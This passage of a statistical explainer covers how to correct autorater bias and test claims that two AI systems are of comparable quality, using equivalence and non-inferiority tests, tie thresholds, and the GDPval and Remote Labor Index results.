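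| Method | Mistral Large as autorater | Gemma 4 31B as autorater |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, labels for both models | +14.9 | +13.7 |

When both models were given the same error rates, the correction made the wrong answer worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. In that case the Rogan–Gladen formula divides the uncorrected gap by J, so −12.7 divided by 0.38 becomes −33. Because J is positive here, the division can enlarge the gap but can't reverse it.

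The main problem was that the autoraters' error rates depended on which model they were judging. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 31B was just as strict with Gemma 3, its predecessor, so an evaluator can't assume that an autorater will favour models from its own family.

Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. Fiedler concludes that no method is trustworthy when J is close to zero, as it was for Mistral Large's grades of Gemma 3 (0.09).

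Correcting with shared error rates can reverse the ranking of closely matched systems, even with better autoraters. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3's true lead was only 0.3 points, and J did not differ significantly between the models. This correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one autorater and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true lead.

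Fiedler recommends reporting each model's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals, and the difference in J between models. For a pairwise win rate, the equivalent is a confusion matrix from the two systems being compared. An evaluator who replaces either system should collect a new random sample of human labels before correcting the win rate. Even a few dozen labels can reveal a bias as large as the one in the biology test, but they are too few to detect a bias of two or three points.

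## Claiming that two outputs are of comparable quality

When a company replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one, it usually wants to tell customers that the quality is comparable. Any of four findings might lie behind that claim:

- A statistical test found no significant difference between the two systems.
- The half-tie win rate is close to 50%.
- The new system wins or ties at least half the time.
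- The difference is smaller than a margin that the evaluator fixed in advance.

Only the last of these tests whether the systems are equivalent. The others can all be true of systems that differ a great deal.

Suppose A has 9 wins, 2 ties and 9 losses over 20 prompts. Its win rate is 50% and the difference is not significant, but the 95% interval is ± 21 points, so A's true win rate could be 30% or 70%. Small tests rarely find a significant difference, so if evaluators could treat the lack of one as proof of equal quality, they could most easily get that proof by collecting very little data.

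The win-or-tie rate has a different flaw, which is that ties inflate it. A system with no wins, 60 ties and 40 losses scores 60%. Two equally good systems each score 50% plus half the share of ties. If 62% of comparisons are ties, equal systems would both score 81%, so a score of 50% would be far below parity.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test assumes that the systems differ unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as comparable quality. A range of 45% to 55% for the half-tie win rate allows either system to lead by up to 10 points in net margin. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the win rate is above 45% and one for whether it is below 55%, and can claim equivalence only if both succeed.

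If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses only one end of it, leaving 5% on each side.

Requiring the confidence interval to fit inside the margin reverses the incentive to collect little data, because a small sample gives an interval too wide to fit. If two systems are exactly equal and never tie, an evaluator needs about 860 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing with a win-rate margin of 45% to 55%. If 62% of comparisons are ties, about 325 are enough.

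A company that switches to a cheaper model doesn't mind if the new one is better, so it needs only the lower test, which checks whether the new model's win rate is above 45%. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If the two systems are equal and there are no ties, about 620 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing. Despite the test's name, a model that passes may still be slightly worse than the old one, by less than the margin.

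The margin should depend on what happens to the output. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models against human professionals, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time a firm would need if an expert reviewed each model output and redid the unsatisfactory ones:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − share of usable outputs) × professional's time

Professionals took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's attempt. If the model's own time is negligible, a firm saves time once more than 109 / 404, or 27%, of the outputs are usable. The researchers used each model's win rate as that share. At 12.5%, GPT-4o would have slowed the work down, while GPT-5, at 39.0%, would have made it 1.12 times as fast. A firm that reviews every output can therefore benefit from a model well below parity without having to claim comparable quality, but one that sends outputs to customers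 unreviewed needs a narrow margin for that claim.

### The 500 scores with a margin of 45% to 55%

The 500 comparisons whose winner changed with the tie threshold can also support or rule out a claim of equivalence. The table shows the result of applying the margin at each threshold.

| Tie threshold (t) | A's half-tie win rate | 90% interval | Equivalent? | A wins or ties | B wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
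| 0 | 58% | 54.6% to 61.4% | No, A is better | 64% | 48% |
| 1 | 45% | 42.8% to 47.2% | No, B is better | 76% | 86% |
| 2 | 48% | 46.7% to 49.3% | Yes | 92% | 96% |

With the threshold at 1, both companies could truthfully advertise that their system is as good as or better than its rival at least three quarters of the time. But B is ahead, because it scores above the 81% that two equal systems would each get with 62% ties.

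Each company can choose between two tie thresholds at which it passes the non-inferiority test. Company A passes at 0 and 2 but fails at 1, and company B passes at 1 and 2 but fails at 0.

At a threshold of 2, the systems are equivalent even though the difference between them is statistically significant. The 95% interval, 46.5% to 49.5%, excludes 50%, so B probably has a small lead, but the lead is smaller than the margin.

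But at that threshold, almost any result would fall within the margin. The half-tie win rate can differ from 50% by at most half the share of comparisons that have a winner. Only 12% have a winner here, so the rate had to fall between 44% and 56%. With 90% ties or more, every possible result falls within the margin. An evaluator who raises the threshold therefore needs to narrow the margin as well, or report separately how often each system was much worse. Here A was much worse on 8% of prompts and B on 4%, and a customer might well care about that difference.

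### Why errors make systems look alike

Random errors by the autorater pull the win rate towards 50%. This makes a real difference harder to find in an ordinary test for a difference, but it makes an equivalence test easier to pass.

Suppose people prefer A on 40% of prompts and B on 60%, with no ties, and the autorater agrees with them 65% of the time whichever system they prefer. Its win rate for A is then 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.35, or 47%. With 2,000 comparisons, the 90% interval runs from 45.2% to 48.8%, so A passes the equivalence test although people clearly prefer B. If the autorater chose at random, A would pass almost every time.

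A claim of comparable quality therefore needs stronger evidence about the autorater than a claim that one system is better. The evaluator has to show that the autorater would have found a difference if there had been one, for example by testing it on pairs with a known difference in quality. The evaluator also has to compare the margin with the interval after correction against human labels. In the earlier example of 500 new comparisons, PPI++ with 100 human labels gave a 95% interval of ± 6.6 points, or about ± 5.5 at 90%. Both intervals are too wide to fit between 45% and 55%, even if the estimate were exactly 50%.

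### GDPval's comparison with professionals

GDPval is the best-known attempt to test whether AI output is as good as a professional's. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task takes about seven hours. Experts compared unlabelled deliverables on the 220 public tasks, but some may have guessed which came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

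When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons and lost the other 52.4%. A win-or-tie rate below 50% shows that a system did worse than its opponent in the test, but a system with a rate above 50% may also have lost more often than it won, because the rate includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching experts in quality, which fits the 47.6% figure, but they also wrote that models matched or beat the experts on "just over half the tasks", which contradicts it unless they were counting something else.

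A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. The researchers asked other experts to grade a set of GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26% were unfit for use. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of cases, the new expert disagreed with the original judgement and thought the model's version was better. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so 3% of its losses is nearly 2% of all its deliverables. A model with that catastrophic rate could pass a non-inferiority test, but a hospital or law firm might still find the rate unacceptable.

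Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gave three rates for each of three models. The shares of ties and losses and the half-tie win rates in this table were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Half-tie win rate | Wins or ties | "No ties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.2% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 60.4% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
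| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

OpenAI did not define the "no ties" rate. Leaving out the ties would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 63.1%, so the "no ties" rate must be something else, perhaps the result when experts had to pick a winner. If so, and if both rates cover the same comparisons, experts who had called a tie chose the model about 53% of the time. That would be good evidence for counting a tie as half a win.

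OpenAI concluded from the 70.9% that GPT-5.2 Thinking was its first model to perform "at or above a human expert level". That conclusion holds for these tasks because the model won 49.8% of comparisons and lost only 29.1%. The 70.9% does not itself support it. If the test used the same 220 tasks, and each task counts as a single observation, the 95% interval for the half-tie win rate is about 60% ± 6 percentage points. The model therefore comfortably passes a non-inferiority test, and was probably better than the professionals on average.

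However, the win-or-tie rate exaggerates the progress since GPT-5. It rose by 32 points, of which almost 18 came from ties, while the win rate that counts each tie as half a win rose by 23. The increase in ties from 3% to 21% may mean that the outputs were closer in quality, or that the graders used the tie option more freely. The win-or-tie rate also makes the two GPT-5.2 models look more alike than they were. They are 3.2 points apart on wins or ties, but 10.2 points apart on wins alone.

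In a poster on GDPval for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues measure progress against a "50% parity line". They report that several models are above the line and that the top model reaches roughly 74% wins and ties. On that measure, wins would equal losses at 57% with GPT-5.2 Pro's share of ties and at 61% with GPT-5.2 Thinking's. Both models score above those levels, but a model with 21% ties and a score of 55% would be above the poster's line and still lose more often than it won.

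A chart of wins alone has the opposite problem. The research group Epoch AI shows GDPval's win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. GPT-5.2 Thinking's win rate is 49.8%, which looks like a narrow defeat even though the model won far more often than it lost.

### The latest results and what they leave out

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI published only the win-or-tie rate. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.4* that the model matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, which describes the measure accurately. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) listed rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had credited the GPT-5.2 results to expert human judges, but it did not specify who graded the GPT-5.5 results.

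GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. Without the share of ties, its win rate with ties counted as half could be anywhere from 42.5%, if it never won, to 84.9%, if it never tied. It needs to win only 15.1% of comparisons to reach parity, and it almost certainly wins far more, since GPT-5.2 Thinking already won 49.8%. The missing tie shares matter more for comparing the models with each other. GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 could come entirely from ties, and Claude could even have more wins.

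OpenAI's later announcements omit the human comparison. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, reports Elo ratings from GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's dataset. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's table of Elo ratings lists only models, so it can't show whether any of them is as good as a professional, but it can suggest which models are close to each other. A margin of 45% to 55% in win rate corresponds to a gap of about 35 Elo points. GPT-5.6 Sol (1,748) and Claude Fable 5 (1,760) are only 12 points apart, though the ratings would need intervals to establish equivalence. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra was about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives it an expected win rate of about 44%, just outside the margin. Astra took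 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol.

GDPval is still used for other purposes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), OpenAI's economists compared GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with changes in how much business users relied on OpenAI's frontier models, and found a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments. With so few departments, this could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that GDPval gains matter to the people who use the models.

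All these results, including parity on GDPval, are also limited to self-contained tasks that someone has already defined clearly. Expert graders rated 89% of the public GDPval tasks as well specified. Models did best on tasks that take under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

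### When the autorater and the experts disagree

OpenAI offers GDPval's autorater as a free service. Its graded agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. Both figures were highest for weaker models, whose work is easy to distinguish from a professional's. Because the autorater also agrees less with experts on the output of capable OpenAI models, it is least reliable where claims of parity with professionals are most likely and OpenAI has the most at stake.

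Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run AI evaluations, includes a replication of GDPval. Its developers ran GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and submitted the deliverables to OpenAI's autorater, which gave an average score of 47.3% ± 6.2. OpenAI's official leaderboard lists 31.9% wins and 34.6% wins or ties for the same model, which is a win rate of about 33% if ties count as half a win.

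On the leaderboard, professionals won more than twice as often as GPT-5 at low effort, but someone who saw only the autorater's score could conclude that the two were close and that the difference was not significant. An equivalence test with a margin of 45% to 55% would have prevented this mistake, because the autorater's 90% interval runs from about 42% to 52%, which extends below the margin.

The treatment of ties explains little of the gap. The developers did not state how the average score counts ties, but the leaderboard has only 2.7% of them. Random variation in the grading is also an unlikely explanation, since even the bottom of the autorater's 95% interval, 41.1%, is above the leaderboard's win-or-tie rate. The two results differ in other ways besides the grader:

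- The autorater graded new deliverables, not the ones the experts had seen. In the original study, the researchers sampled each model three times per task.
- The replication gave GPT-5 general command-line and Python tools in place of OpenAI's code interpreter. In the original study, OpenAI's models also had web search.
- The replication left out two software packages and replaced a third. The two missing ones connect to commercial databases, so they probably mattered little.
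- The autorater graded 219 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues had marked 12 as ungradable, so the score may include tasks that the autorater can't judge properly.

Better tools or a lucky run could have improved the deliverables, but a 14-point gain from those alone would be surprising. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, its win rate rose by only 5 points.

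The autorater's errors could explain most of the gap, even if it does not favour OpenAI's models. Suppose it matches the experts 65.7% of the time, whether they prefer the model or the professional. Because ties are so rare, it would turn a true win rate of 33.3% into 0.333 × 0.657 + 0.667 × 0.343, or 44.8%, which is well inside the autorater's interval. Its lower agreement on OpenAI's stronger models would push the figure even closer to 50%. A preference for OpenAI's models may add to the gap, but the replication can't show whether it does. Separating these causes would require experts to grade the new deliverables, or the autorater to grade the ones the experts graded.

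### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) also compares AI work with a professional's, and its results are much lower. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as the professional's. Its score is therefore a win-or-tie rate, like GDPval's headline figure.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on freelance projects, far below the 47.6% that Claude Opus 4.1 had scored on GDPval. Both measures give full credit for a match, so the treatment of ties can't explain the difference. The systems were different, but the difference in the tasks probably matters more. A GDPval task is a self-contained request with its files attached, while a freelance project has to satisfy a client. If a company claims "professional quality" based on one benchmark, results on the other could contradict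 it.

Scores on the index have risen fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. Even at the best of these scores, the professional's work was better on 58.7% of projects. Claude Fable 5.2's half-tie win rate can't be higher than 41.3%, even if none of its successes were ties, so it would fail a non-inferiority test with a limit of 45%. Clients may find it more useful to know that an agent can now match a professional on about two projects in five, if someone can identify which projects those are.

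### What a comparability claim should report

A reader can check a claim of comparable quality if the evaluator publishes five things:

1. **The tie threshold.** State when and why the evaluator chose it, and whether the conclusion changes at any other threshold.
2. **The share of ties.** Separate ties that the autorater called from those created by conflicting verdicts in the two orders, and from pairs in which both outputs were bad.
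3. **All three rates.** Give the wins-only rate, the half-tie win rate and the win-or-tie rate, for both systems.
4. **The margin.** Give the range fixed in advance, the decision it serves and the 90% interval, and state whether the test was for equivalence or only for non-inferiority.
5. **The human check.** Give the number of human labels on outputs from these two systems, the autorater's agreement next to the human ceiling, and the corrected win rate with its interval.

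For the 500 comparisons, with a tie threshold of 1 and an equivalence margin of 45% to 55%, the report could read, "A won 14% of comparisons, tied 62% and lost 24%. Its half-tie win rate was 45% (90% interval 42.8% to 47.2%), so we did not show that the systems are equivalent. A won or tied 76% of comparisons, and B won or tied 86%. A leads if slight preferences count as wins, and the systems are equivalent if only the strongest preferences do."

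The write-up would also include the human check, in which A had a win rate of 51% over 100 labelled comparisons, with a 90% interval from about 44% to 58%. That interval extends past the margin at both ends, so the human labels don't establish equivalence either. If the results stayed the same, about 290 labels would be enough to establish it.
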